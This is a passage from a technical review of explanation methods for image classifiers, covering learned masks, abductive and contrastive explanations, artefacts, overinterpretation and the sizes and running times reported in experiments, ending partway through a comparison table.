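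The user can detect this problem by running the network once on the binary mask and checking whether the class has changed. If it has, the user can lower the cutoff until the class returns. The user must also decide how much confidence the binary mask should preserve. Kelly and Chockler call an explanation δ-confident if it keeps at least a share δ of the original confidence, and they use extra "adjustment pixels" to match that confidence exactly. If the confidence in A is 1/(1 + exp(−score)), {a} has a confidence of 82% and the full image 99.6%, so {a} is 0.8-confident but not 0.9-confident.

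A search that uses only binary masks avoids the cutoff. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for "sufficient input subsets", small sets of features that reach a chosen confidence when average values from the data replace all other features. Their search starts with every pixel and repeatedly hides the one whose removal lowers the confidence least, until all are hidden. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. On the four-pixel image with black fill, it hides d, then b and c, and finally a. Restoring a brings back class A, so the result is {a}.

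The search continues after the confidence first drops below the threshold because hiding more pixels may raise it again. Hiding any single pixel in the final set takes the confidence below the threshold, but hiding two at once might not, so the set may not be subset-minimal. The search runs the network about 300,000 times for an MNIST image. It returns nothing if the average image already reaches the threshold.

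### Shapes that come from the mask

If a mask on a blank white image keeps only the pixels along the strokes of a 7 and fills the rest with black, the network receives a white 7 on a black background. Every kept pixel has its original value, but the digit comes entirely from the choice of pixels to hide. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, give this as the reason why a preserved prediction does not prove that the kept pixels caused it. When the fill is grey, the positions of the hidden pixels can carry information too.

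Such artefacts also occur when a mask is meant to destroy a prediction. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an example of such a deletion mask from Fong and Vedaldi's work. The mask should have hidden the maypole in the centre of the photograph, but it left the maypole visible and lowered the score by creating patterns in the sky.

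Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, measure artefacts by counting edges. They run an edge detector on the original image and on the masked one, and define the hallucination score as

(edge pixels in the masked image that are not edge pixels in the original) / (edge pixels in the original)

In one example, a mask without smoothness constraints was applied to a photograph of a barn and produced a barn outline that was not in the photograph. Checking the class could not have revealed the problem, because the photograph did show a barn. On 500 ImageNet images, masks of this kind had very high hallucination scores, while extremal perturbations, which use smooth masks, scored close to zero. Yet the unconstrained masks ranked first on one measure of confidence retained relative to the amount of image information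 kept. A mask's small size and high confidence can therefore both result from artefacts.

Smooth masks have the opposite weakness. They cannot separate fine details that lie close together. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, a smooth mask keeps parts of both the child and the harp. Kolek and colleagues therefore apply the mask to the image's shearlet transform. This transform writes the image as a sum of small, elongated wave patterns with different positions, sizes and directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. Their method, ShearletX, learns which coefficients to keep and replaces the others with random noise. In the harp photograph, it kept the harp and removed most of the child.

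They also prove that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create edges. As the wave patterns get finer, the coefficients shrink slowly at an edge and fast elsewhere. Masking multiplies them by numbers between 0 and 1, which cannot make them shrink more slowly, so no new edge can appear. The theorem assumes idealised images with unlimited resolution, but the experimental results roughly agree with it. ShearletX had moderately higher hallucination scores than the smooth masks, but its worst scores were far below those of the unconstrained masks.

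The theorem covers the picture that ShearletX displays, which contains only the masked coefficients, but during optimisation the network receives these coefficients with noise added. The result is also not a set of kept pixels, since each wave pattern covers many pixels and the colours can change. The definitions of sufficiency therefore don't apply to it, and it can't be compared directly with an AXp.

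The hallucination score also misses some misleading masks, because it counts only added edges. If black fill hides the left-hand curves of a handwritten 8, the rest looks like a 3. The only new edges are at the few places where the mask cuts the stroke, so the score is close to zero.

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) prevents speckle by restricting the mask to a single closed shape around a centre. The distance from the centre to the border varies with direction as a sum of K waves. Each wave takes two numbers, the centre two and the basic radius one, so the optimiser adjusts 2K + 3 numbers. With K = 5, that is 13 numbers instead of the 50,176 values of a full-resolution mask. Starting from nine different positions in one image, the optimiser settled on the same object each time, with small differences in the border.

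A shape like this cannot follow an object with deep hollows or holes, fits elongated objects badly, and includes any uninformative pixels inside the border. The loss also compares the network's internal representations of the edited and original images, so the class needs to be checked separately. The border starts very soft and sharpens during the run. A run ends once the loss stops falling, which may happen before the border is fully sharp, so the user should test the contour again as a binary mask.

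It is unclear whether the contours describe the network any better than other masks. Karimzadeh and colleagues emphasise that the contours have positive faithfulness on DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Faithfulness here is the correlation between pixel importance and the effect of removing pixels. Their main results report a value of 0.045 for 100 ImageNet images, but their results with confidence intervals report −0.033 for the same test, with an interval from −0.118 to 0.051. These data do not establish a positive correlation.

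### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested how networks respond to heavily masked images, which are unlike their training data. They reduced CIFAR-10 images with the backward search described above, keeping about 51 of the 1,024 pixels and replacing the rest with one colour. A ResNet18 trained on full images classified 95.2% of the full test images correctly and 94.8% of the reduced ones. When the 51 pixels were chosen at random, its accuracy was 10.1%, chance level for ten classes. Four people shown reduced versions of 100 images classified 19.2% correctly.

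The three types of network tested were on average slightly more confident about the reduced images than about the full ones. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used gradients to hide many pixels per step, and the Inception v3 network reached 90% confidence with only 9% of an image on average. In an image of a pizza, the kept pixels were mostly on the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to a person.

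Carter and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the networks and the data. If a network relies on nonsensical patterns, a faithful explanation must show them, and a method that favours natural-looking regions would hide the problem. To test whether the patterns are real, they trained new networks only on the reduced images. A new ResNet18 reached 95.0% on the reduced test images, compared with 51.3% when trained and tested on random pixels. In MIT's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem".

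The 95.0% is weaker evidence than it seems. For every image, including the test images, the search chose pixels that supported the first network's prediction, so their positions may reveal that prediction, just as the positions of the kept pixels formed a 7 on the blank image. A new network could learn to match the first network's accuracy using only the pixels' positions, not their values. Random positions cannot reveal the prediction, so the 51.3% is better evidence that a few scattered pixels contain information about the class.

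Another result raises doubts about whether the data is the whole explanation. A second ResNet18, trained separately on the same full images, classified only 25.8% of the first one's reduced images correctly. Carter and colleagues infer that the dataset contains many different patterns and each network learns some of them. But the result would be the same if the search exploited quirks in how one network responds to unfamiliar images.

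Even a correct mask may not show what produced the original prediction. In the three-pixel example from the previous section, p is sufficient on its own under black fill, but the score of the original image, max(3p, 2q + 2r) − 2.5, comes entirely from q and r. The mask {p} correctly describes how the classifier responds to p alone, but it doesn't explain the original score. The same may be true of the sky pixels. They show that the network can confidently predict a traffic light when none is visible, but they don't show that it made no use of the traffic light in the full photograph.

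More realistic fills would make the masked images more familiar to the network. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues cite a recommendation to keep altered images close to the training data, because otherwise it is unclear whether the location or the kind of change affected the network. But Kolek and colleagues avoid fills from in-painting networks, which complete the missing parts of a picture. If the mask hides a cat's eye and the in-painting network draws a new one, the prediction stays the same and the eye looks unnecessary. Gupta and colleagues use a random training photograph as the fill, so the kept pixels have to preserve the class despite competing evidence from that photograph. The fill then has realistic pixel values, but the combined image is still unrealistic.

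Another option is to change the classifier, for example by training it on masked images. Carter and colleagues randomly hid 20% of the pixels during both training and testing, and separately averaged the outputs of several networks. Both measures led to larger sufficient sets, though neither eliminated overinterpretation. Carter and colleagues take larger sets as a sign of less overinterpretation because people classify them more accurately. Random hiding also raised the ResNet18's accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by one percentage point.

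A very small mask may mean that the network has reacted to a spurious pattern, rather than that the mask has isolated the decisive evidence. Images that the networks misclassified had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold tested. This is surprising, since the networks were less confident about the misclassified images and should have needed more of their pixels to reach the same threshold.

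### Masks for a class the network did not predict

The optimiser can learn a mask for any class, even one to which the network assigns almost no probability. Gupta and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture that a network classifies as "ship" with at least 99% confidence, with at most 0.001% for "cat". When they learned a mask for "cat" and used it in the insertion test, starting from a grey image, the confidence in "cat" averaged about 18%. For a picture of a bird, a mask for "frog" gave an average confidence in "frog" of 71%. They learned both masks with a roughness penalty, the usual remedy for artefacts.

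A mask can mislead without introducing artefacts, even when the score is a weighted sum. It can favour either class by keeping only the pixels that raise the score or only those that lower it. In the four-pixel image with black fill, keeping {a} gives class A, while keeping {d} or no pixels at all gives not-A. If we accept {a} as an explanation for A because the masked image is in class A, we must also accept {d} as an explanation for not-A.

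Gupta and colleagues therefore propose to test masks for several classes. Let f be the network's confidence in a class for the original image and g its average confidence during the insertion test. Apart from small thresholds that prevent tiny confidences from dominating, they define

completeness = min(g / f, 1) and soundness = min(f / g, 1)

Completeness is low when the mask yields little confidence in a class that scores highly on the original image, and soundness is low when the mask yields more confidence in a class than the original image does. For one photograph, the network's confidence was 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". With a weak roughness penalty, the insertion averages were 0.70 and 0.29. Completeness was perfect for both classes, but soundness for "desktop computer" was only about 0.45. A stronger penalty lowered the averages to 0.65 and 0.15, which raised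 soundness for "desktop computer" to almost 0.9 and reduced completeness only a little.

The next table gives results for 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each image's scores are those of its worst class. The standard version of Gupta and colleagues' method learns the mask at a quarter of the image's resolution in each direction.

| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
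|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, standard version | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The same with a weaker roughness penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| The same at full resolution | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| The same with grey fill during optimisation | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Roughness penalties and coarse grids make masks look tidier. More importantly, the table suggests that they make it much harder to find a mask for a wrong class, while masks for likely classes remain almost as good. The cat and the frog show that the improvement is only partial.

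The soundness score has weaknesses too. A method can score well by returning the same mask for every class the user asks for, and Gupta and colleagues found that one earlier method did this. The score also counts some real evidence as an error. If a photograph shows a computer on a desk, a mask that hides the desk should increase the network's confidence in "desktop computer", because the network no longer divides its confidence between two objects.

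A mask for a class other than the predicted one can be useful. *Less is More* (2024) takes photographs of birds that a network misclassified and searches for regions that raise its confidence in the correct species. If such a region exists, something in the rest of the photograph may have caused the error. But masks can raise the network's confidence in many classes, so finding a region that does this for the correct species is weak evidence on its own. The evidence would be stronger if the same search, run for several wrong species, gave clearly lower confidence.

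### Why an AXp cannot support another class

No set of pixels can be robustly sufficient for a class that the network did not predict. To prove this, suppose S is robustly sufficient for some class k, so that

class(x_S; z) = k for every z in Ω

The region Ω contains the original image x, because x's values all lie in the pixel range and its distance from itself is 0, which is within any radius ε. We can therefore choose z = x. The image (x_S; x) takes both the pixels in S and the others from x, so it is x itself, and k = class(x), the predicted class.

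The proof doesn't use minimality, so it also holds for weak abductive explanations. The unaltered picture of the ship is a counterexample to any proposed AXp for "cat", whichever pixels the explanation keeps. For the same reason, an AXp for a misclassified bird can only explain the wrong species that the network predicted, so it can't answer the question about those birds.

The argument fails for baseline sufficiency because hidden pixels are filled only with black, blur or some other replacement, so the original image is not among the images tested. It also fails for probabilistic sufficiency. Suppose the hidden pixels in the four-pixel image take random values between 0 and 0.2. If no pixel is kept, the score is at most 0.2 × (3 + 2 + 2) − 1.5 = −0.1, so the class is always not-A and the empty set is sufficient for the wrong class with probability 1.

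A learned-mask method could get the same protection by adding the original image to its fills. This would rule out the mask for "cat", but it would not help choose between the two masks for "ship", since that fill turns both into the original picture. The mask that produced an artificial barn would also pass, because the original photograph was already classified as "barn". Ruling it out requires a fill that removes the artificial outline and changes the class. A verifier searches the whole region for such fills.

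## Several valid explanations for one image

An AXp can support only the predicted class, but that class usually has many AXps. The four-pixel image has {a, d}, {b, d}, {c, d} and {a, b, c}, and the deletion algorithm's testing order determines which one it returns. Someone who sees only {c, d} might think that a is unimportant, although a has a larger weight than c. Learned masks have the same problem because they depend on the loss weights, the fill and the random seed. An explanation without background pixels may reassure someone who is checking whether a network relies on the background of its photographs, but another valid explanation of the same image could contain many background pixels.

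### What one AXp proves about a pixel

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature as necessary if it is in every AXp, relevant if it is in at least one, and irrelevant if it is in none. In the four-pixel image, every pixel is relevant but none is necessary.

A single AXp shows only that its pixels are relevant and that the pixels outside it are not necessary. Other AXps may omit some of its pixels or include some that it leaves out. For example, {c, d} shows that c and d are relevant and that a and b are not necessary. A weak abductive explanation proves less, because a pixel that the algorithm kept after a timeout may not be in any AXp.

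### Contrastive explanations

We can learn about the other AXps by looking for pixels that could change the class. Let Y be a set of pixels and K all the others. Y can change the class when

class(x_K; z) ≠ class(x) for at least one fill z in Ω

If no smaller part of Y can do this, Y is a contrastive explanation, or CXp. In the four-pixel image over the full range, the score stays at or above 1.5 when one pixel changes, and at or above 0.5 when two of a, b and c change. Changing d together with any other pixel can bring the score below zero, and so can changing a, b and c together. The CXps are therefore {a, d}, {b, d}, {c, d} and {a, b, c}, the same sets as the AXps.

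Ignatiev and colleagues point out that a CXp makes a change of class possible but doesn't guarantee it. If a and d both turn mid-grey, the score is 5.5 − 1.5 − 2 = 2 and the class is still A.

The two families coincide here only because the original score, 5.5, is half the total weight of 11. A set of kept pixels is sufficient when the hidden weights total less than 5.5, and so the kept weights total more than 5.5. A set can change the class when its weights total at least 5.5. No set totals exactly 5.5, so both conditions select the same sets. At a radius of ε = 0.7, the families differ. The AXps are {d}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, and the CXps are {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}.

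In both cases, each AXp shares at least one pixel with every CXp. *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that this always holds, using a 1980s result about diagnosing faults. A set that shares an element with every set in a family is called a hitting set of that family. The paper proves that the AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa.

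In the proof, S is a set of kept pixels. If S misses some CXp entirely, all the pixels of that CXp can take the values that change the class, so S isn't sufficient. Conversely, if S isn't sufficient, some fill of the other pixels changes the class, so those pixels include a CXp, and S misses it. S is therefore sufficient exactly when it hits every CXp, and the AXps are the minimal such sets. The other half follows in the same way.

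Each pixel in an AXp blocks at least one CXp that the other pixels in the AXp do not. In the AXp {c, d}, pixel c blocks the CXp {a, b, c}, and pixel d blocks {a, d} and {b, d}.

The duality can also show that an explanation is as small as possible, which the deletion algorithm can't do. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) uses the fact that a smallest hitting set of all the CXps is a smallest AXp. Sometimes a few CXps are enough to show that an AXp is smallest. In the four-pixel image, no single pixel is in all three of the CXps {a, b, c}, {a, d} and {b, d}, so every AXp has at least two pixels, and {a, d} is one of the smallest.

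### In every AXp, in some or in none

A pixel is in every AXp exactly when it is a CXp on its own. Huang, Cooper and colleagues show that this can be determined with a single check, in which the verifier fixes every other pixel and searches for a value of this one that changes the predicted class. Because only one pixel is free, the check should be among the easiest for a verifier.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues found a background cue this way. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to tell real MNIST digits from fakes produced by an image generator. For a real 6, some of the pixels that could each change the answer to "fake" on their own were at the edge of the image. The generator tends to leave a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to use them. By the duality, every AXp for that 6 contains all the pixels that can change the answer on their own,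 so the cue appears whatever order the pixels are tested in.

Background cues usually involve many pixels, none of which is individually necessary for the prediction. The same check works for a whole region, with the object kept and the entire background freed. If there is a counterexample, every AXp contains at least one background pixel. Otherwise, some AXp lies entirely within the object. Suppose c and d are the background of the four-pixel image. With only a and b kept, the score can fall to 5.5 − 2 − 4 = −0.5, so every AXp contains c or d, although neither pixel is in all of them.

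For photographs, this check is weak when pixels can take any value in the full range. A counterexample will almost always exist, even for a network that ignores ordinary backgrounds, because a fill could add a second, larger object to the background. The reverse check, which fixes the background and lets the object's pixels vary, is more informative. If the class can't change, the background alone was enough to determine it.

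Deciding whether a pixel is in at least one AXp is harder. To show that it is, we need a sufficient set, of any size, that stops being sufficient without that pixel. Every AXp inside that set then contains the pixel. To show that a pixel is in no AXp, we have to rule out all such sets. For neural networks, Huang, Cooper and colleagues place this membership problem in Σ₂ᴾ, the class that also contains the search for a smallest robust explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature is in some AXp exactly when it is in some CXp, so searching for CXps instead doesn't avoid the difficulty. A user can therefore often prove that a background pixel is relevant, but rarely that it is irrelevant.

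### Listing all the AXps

With a complete list of AXps, we could simply look up each pixel. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues use the duality to produce such a list. Their algorithm picks a minimal set of pixels that hits every CXp found so far, and a solver tests whether keeping only that set is sufficient. If it is, the set is an AXp. If it isn't, the other pixels can change the class, and the algorithm shrinks them to a new CXp. On the four-pixel image, the search could go like this:

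| Pixels kept | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | −5.5 | new CXp {a, b, c} |
| a | −2.5 | new CXp {b, d} |
| b | −3.5 | new CXp {a, d} |
| a, b | −0.5 | new CXp {c, d} |
| a, d | 1.5 | AXp |
| b, d | 0.5 | AXp |
| c, d | 0.5 | AXp |
| a, b, c | 1.5 | AXp |

After the last row, no untested minimal hitting set remains, so both lists are complete.

For real images, there can be far too many AXps to list. For example, suppose a classifier outputs A when the total brightness of a 784-pixel image is at least half the maximum. For an all-white image, any 392 pixels are sufficient and no 391 are, so there are more than 10^234 AXps. Trained networks may have fewer, but each AXp takes at least one verifier call, and listing them all also requires finding all the CXps.

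Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, listed all the AXps of images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, again for classifiers made of decision trees rather than neural networks. For 28 × 28 images, they stopped after two hours and used the incomplete list as their reference. They used the lists to calculate the share of AXps that contain each pixel, which they call formal feature attribution. In the four-pixel image, the share is 75% for d and 50% for each of the others. Pixel a has the same share as b and c despite its larger weight, because the three are interchangeable in the AXps.

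This share seems biased as a measure of a feature's influence in images, where neighbouring pixels often carry the same information, although *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls it unbiased. Suppose a network needs pixel p and any one of ten background pixels. There are ten AXps, each with p and one background pixel, so each background pixel has a share of only 10%. The background would look faint on a heatmap, although every AXp includes one of its pixels. The CXps show this dependence, because the ten background pixels together form one of them. Cooper and Amgoud warn that ignoring the constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant AXps, and these would distort the shares too.

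### Destroying the class under one fill

The deletion version of a learned mask resembles a search for a CXp, but it tries only the fills used in training. With black fill, it can find {a, b, c} in the four-pixel image but none of the three CXps that contain d, since d is already black. With white fill, it finds nothing, because even the all-white image is in class A.

If replacing a region with some fill in the pixel range changes the class, the remaining pixels don't guarantee the class, and the region contains a CXp. For example, if greying out the background changes the class, every full-range AXp must contain a background pixel. If the class stays the same, the test shows only that the remaining pixels are enough for that class when the background is grey.

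*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly et al., 2025) defines a version of relevance that uses a single fill. A pixel is a cause of the class if there is a set of other pixels such that hiding any or all of them preserves the class, but hiding the pixel along with the whole set changes it. With black fill, pixel a is a cause because hiding b and c preserves the class, but hiding a as well changes it. Pixel d is not a cause under black fill, although it is in most of the AXps.

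The duality can also fail under one fixed fill. In the earlier ladybug photograph, adding a few pixels to a sufficient set changed the label to "eft". Hiding only the pixels that were still masked therefore loses the label "ladybug", even though none of them is in the sufficient set. A preservation mask and a deletion mask of the same photograph may thus share no pixels, and both may be correct for their fill.

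### How much masks vary

Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS with five random seeds per image and measured the overlap between masks as the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. For masks that preserve the confidence in a class, the overlap averaged 0.62 on ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, and 0.60 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. Two masks of equal size with an overlap of 0.62 share about three quarters of their pixels. Another seed might not select the same few background pixels at the border of a mask, so they are weak evidence of a background cue.

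But a mask can be stable without being the only good one. The SEAMS algorithm starts from the same uniform mask each time, so changing the seed seems to change only the random distractors, blurs and crops. In the earlier three-pixel example, the search that starts with every pixel kept always ends at {q, r}, even though p alone is sufficient.

The overlap between the two networks was only 0.13. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on different evidence, but their transfer test suggests another possibility. They kept the top 10% of pixels from each mask, estimated the rest from neighbouring pixels, and gave the result to both networks. The table shows the average confidence in the class, in per cent, over 100 images.

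| Source of the kept pixels | Tested on ViT-S/16 | Tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Mask learned on ViT-S/16 | 58.8 | 53.6 |
| Mask learned on ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3 | 67.7 |
| Random pixels | 51.6 | 43.9 |

On the transformer, the other network's masks worked about as well as the transformer's own. So at least some of the images probably contain several regions that the transformer can use, and its own mask shows only one of them. The evidence is moderate, because the transferred masks beat random pixels by only 9 to 10 points. Still, if one network's mask covers the animal and another's covers the grass, the first network may also use the grass. Testing each mask on the other network is an easy way to check.

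Photographs with several similar objects can also have several valid explanations. When an image contained many strawberries or monitors, SEAMS usually selected one or a few of them. Trędowicz and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, since one object is enough to preserve the prediction. *EXP-CAM* shows separate masks for the different otters in one photograph, each of which supports the class. Grass or water that is typical of a class could also support it separately from the animal. A mask on the animal therefore doesn't rule out a background cue, so the user should also run the search with the animal hidden.

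A mask that includes the background is more informative, but it still needs a follow-up test. *EXP-CAM* shows a stinkhorn mushroom that a network misclassified as a goldfish, with a mask that covers both the mushroom and the background. In another example, the mask keeps a dog and its leash, which *EXP-CAM* interprets as a shortcut learned from the training data. But the size of a mask depends on the loss weights, so they may be why the leash is included. Hiding only the leash with a chosen fill and rerunning the network would show whether the prediction needs the leash under that fill.

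### Paths of sufficient explanations

Making a mask smaller can also bring in regions that the larger mask left out. In *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, Luss and Dhurandhar (2021) ran an earlier mask method, CEM-PP, at four sparsity settings on 95 celebrity photographs. Every mask preserved the class, but on average only 48 to 62% of the regions in a mask were also in the one before it.

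The paper's own method, PSEM, produces a sequence of masks, starting with the whole image. At each step it minimises the sum of a class loss, a size penalty that grows over the sequence, and a penalty for differing from the previous mask. Once removed, a region cannot return, and every mask must preserve the predicted class. On the celebrity photographs, the average number of regions fell from 149 to 69, then 28, then 24.

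Luss and Dhurandhar showed 37 participants explanations from an accurate and an inaccurate digit classifier and asked which of the two had predicted a given digit. Participants answered correctly 58.9% of the time with PSEM and 41.1% with CEM-PP. They saw several masks with PSEM instead of one, so the improvement may be due to the extra information rather than PSEM's stability.

The method forces the masks to be nested, so their stability is not evidence that the image has only one good explanation. In the three-pixel example, a path that drops p first stops at {q, r}, because neither q nor r is sufficient alone, and it never shows that p alone is sufficient. The deletion algorithm also produces a nested path, for instance from {a, b, c, d} to {b, c, d} to {c, d}. It proves sufficiency at each step, but it too follows only one sequence of deletions.

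A path is most useful for checking background cues when it removes the background early and the class survives, because the network then doesn't need the background under that fill. If the background stays until the end, another path might have removed it first. In one portrait classified as a young, smiling woman, PSEM ended on the forehead and CEM-PP on the cheek. Luss and Dhurandhar suspect that the cheek is an artefact, because a forehead is more useful for judging age. But both regions preserved the class, and a network may use features that a person would not. Dismissing a region because it looks implausible can therefore miss the cues that a background check is meant to find.

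## Size, running time and scale in reported experiments

An image can have many valid explanations, so the size of an explanation depends on the method that found it as well as on the network. Papers in both families compare methods by size and running time. The reported times give a fair idea of which networks each method can handle, but the sizes are harder to compare because the papers use different networks, fills and radii.

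### Masks of about ten pixels

In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail and colleagues compare their masks of about 8 to 16 pixels with the much larger abductive explanations for the same three-layer MNIST network and conclude that the masks are "sharper, more faithful".

The pictures support the description "sharper" but not "more faithful". Suhail and colleagues don't report how many pixels the abductive explanations keep, how they computed these explanations, or which perturbation region they used. Without these details, readers can't tell how much of the difference in size comes from the stronger guarantee and how much from the search method.

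Black fill also makes small masks easy to get on MNIST, where the background is already black. A mask that keeps 12 pixels still leaves the whole original background in place, so the test image matches the original on hundreds of pixels, but only 12 count toward the mask's size. Similarly, in the four-pixel image, the mask {a} is smaller than the AXp {a, d} only because black fill supplies d.

The noise in the robustness loss may make the masks depend less on the black fill. But the reported class and confidence are for the black-filled image, so they don't show how often the class stays the same under noise.

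A better argument for calling the masks "faithful" is that they are meant to preserve the network's confidence, which an AXp doesn't guarantee. Under black fill, the AXp {a, d} lowers the confidence in class A from 99.6% to 82%. Suhail and colleagues state that the masks preserve confidence for the digits. In several of their ImageNet examples, however, it rises steeply, from 0.26 to 0.53 for a dog, from 0.10 to 0.62 for some apples, and from 0.28 to 0.91 for a charger that the network mistook for a radio. For a basketball hoop it barely changes, from 0.89 to 0.90. The charger's mask more than triples the network's confidence in a wrong answer, so it does not reproduce the network's response to the original image.

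Suhail and colleagues call the masks minimal but leave formal guarantees to future work. For masks this small, they could have checked minimality by brute force, since 12 pixels have 4,096 subsets and 16 have 65,536. Running a three-layer network on each subset with black fill would show whether any smaller part of the mask preserves the class. Testing single removals wouldn't be enough under a fixed fill, because removing several pixels together can preserve the class even when removing any one of them changes it.

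### Abductive explanations on small and medium networks

Boumazouza and colleagues report explanation sizes and running times for four small networks. One is a convolutional network for MNIST with 20 neurons in its last hidden layer and 96% accuracy. On this network, at a radius of ε = 0.05, VeriX+ keeps 160 pixels on average and takes 57 seconds, while FAME followed by VeriX+ keeps 114 pixels and takes 34 seconds.

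FAME without the final VeriX+ phase keeps 122 pixels and takes 5.6 seconds. The final phase takes another 28 seconds and removes about nine pixels. Some of the 122 pixels may be removable, but the set is still smaller than the 160-pixel set that VeriX+ finds on its own, from which no pixel can be removed. Subset-minimality is a poor guide to size when the algorithm can reach many different minimal sets.

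The other image collection contains 32 × 32 colour photographs of traffic signs, with ε = 0.01. On a convolutional network, VeriX+ keeps 338 features in 185 seconds, and the combined method keeps 322 in 138 seconds. FAME alone also keeps 322, in 7 seconds, so the slow final phase removes nothing on average here. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, the combined method is six times as fast as VeriX+ but keeps more features, 333 against 313. This is an exception to Boumazouza and colleagues' description of FAME's explanations as consistently smaller than those of VeriX+. A single round of FAME leaves only 243 features on this network, while the version with more rounds leaves 333, even though more rounds should free more features.

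For CIFAR-10, Boumazouza and colleagues count a pixel with its three colour values as one feature. If they do the same for traffic signs, 338 features are a third of the image, compared with 11% if each colour value is a feature.

The CIFAR-10 experiment uses a small ResNet with two residual blocks, trained to resist pixel changes of up to 2/255, which is less than 1% of the brightness range. The explanations use the same radius. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME freed fewer than six of the 1,024 pixels because the bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average, taking about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. The complete pipeline, which also tests the remaining pixels, reportedly frees only 241 and keeps 783. The extra test can't reduce the number of freed pixels, so the two averages may cover different images. Both averages leave more than half of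 the pixels in the explanation.

De Palma and colleagues test much larger networks, the largest with about 230,000 activations and 17 million parameters. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, an explanation under the usual definition contains 452 pixels and takes about four hours to compute. Under their changed definition, which lets pixels whose checks timed out vary in later checks, it contains 457 pixels and takes 74 minutes. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, the times are seven hours and 109 minutes, respectively. These figures are averages over three images, so they indicate little more than the order of magnitude. For a network about a tenth the size, the MNIST times, averaged over ten images, are 45 minutes and 10 minutes.

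Explanation size and running time depend on more than the number of activations. Both papers test a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten neurons. On Boumazouza and colleagues' network, VeriX+ keeps 280 pixels on average at ε = 0.05. FaVeX keeps only 71 on De Palma and colleagues' network at ε = 0.1, although a larger radius should require more pixels. The networks were trained differently, and De Palma and colleagues used a penalty that favours small weights. The averages also cover different kinds of images. Boumazouza and colleagues leave out images whose class can't change within ε, since their explanations are empty. De Palma and colleagues average over the first 100 test images and seem to include such cases.

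The order in which pixels are tested can matter even more. On a traffic-sign network with 100 activations, De Palma and colleagues changed only this order and kept the images, radius and algorithm the same. They got explanations of 852 features on average with the original VeriX order and 287 with their own. In a comparison with learned masks, the abductive explanations would therefore be about three times as large with the VeriX order as with the other.

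### One fill on ImageNet networks

Methods that test only one fill can run on full-size photographs and networks. Kelly and Chockler's program builds on ReX, which Chockler and colleagues describe. ReX cuts the image into four random rectangles and tests which combinations preserve the class when it masks the rest. It then cuts up the smallest successful combination and repeats the process until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels. After 20 runs with different random cuts, it ranks the pixels by how much they contributed and restores them in that order until the class returns.

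Kelly and Chockler report that explanations average 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image, across three networks and three image datasets. Computing an explanation takes about 6 seconds per image for a ResNet50 and about 16 for Swin-T, a vision transformer. Chockler and colleagues report that on ImageNet, ReX keeps 3.3% of the image for a ResNet50, 2.9% for a large ConvNeXt and 16.9% for ViT-B/32, another vision transformer. Their introduction gives a range of 3–5%, which fits the first two networks but not the third.

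These small sets preserve the winning class but may lose most of the confidence. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a ResNet50 recognises a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, and the sufficient set keeps the class with a confidence of 0.04, which can still be the highest among 1,000 classes. They also computed sets that match the original confidence and whose removal changes the class. These sets took up 53% of the image on average, compared with 4% for the small sets, with the same networks and the same fill, because they had to meet more requirements.

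Mask optimisation takes longer than ReX on similar images. Trędowicz and colleagues report about 40 seconds per image for SEAMS at its full 2,000 steps on a consumer graphics card. In their benchmark, SEAMS and extremal perturbations each ran the network forwards and backwards 6,000 times, which took 49 seconds for SEAMS and 40 for extremal perturbations. Cutting SEAMS to 50 steps reduced its time to 5 seconds. Networks trained once to predict masks avoid this optimisation for each image. The budgets of 1.0–1.7% are averages over only ten images, and they limit the mean value of a soft mask rather than the exact number of pixels kept.

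### The figures side by side

In the table, "weights" means the method needs the complete network, and "gradients" means it needs to differentiate through the network. All sizes are averages, except those given as ranges.

| Method | Network and images | Values of the hidden pixels | Kept pixels or features | Time per image | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ | Small convolutional, MNIST | All within 0.05 | 160 (20%) | 57 s | Weights |
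| FAME, then VeriX+ | Same | All within 0.05 | 114 (14%) | 34 s | Weights |
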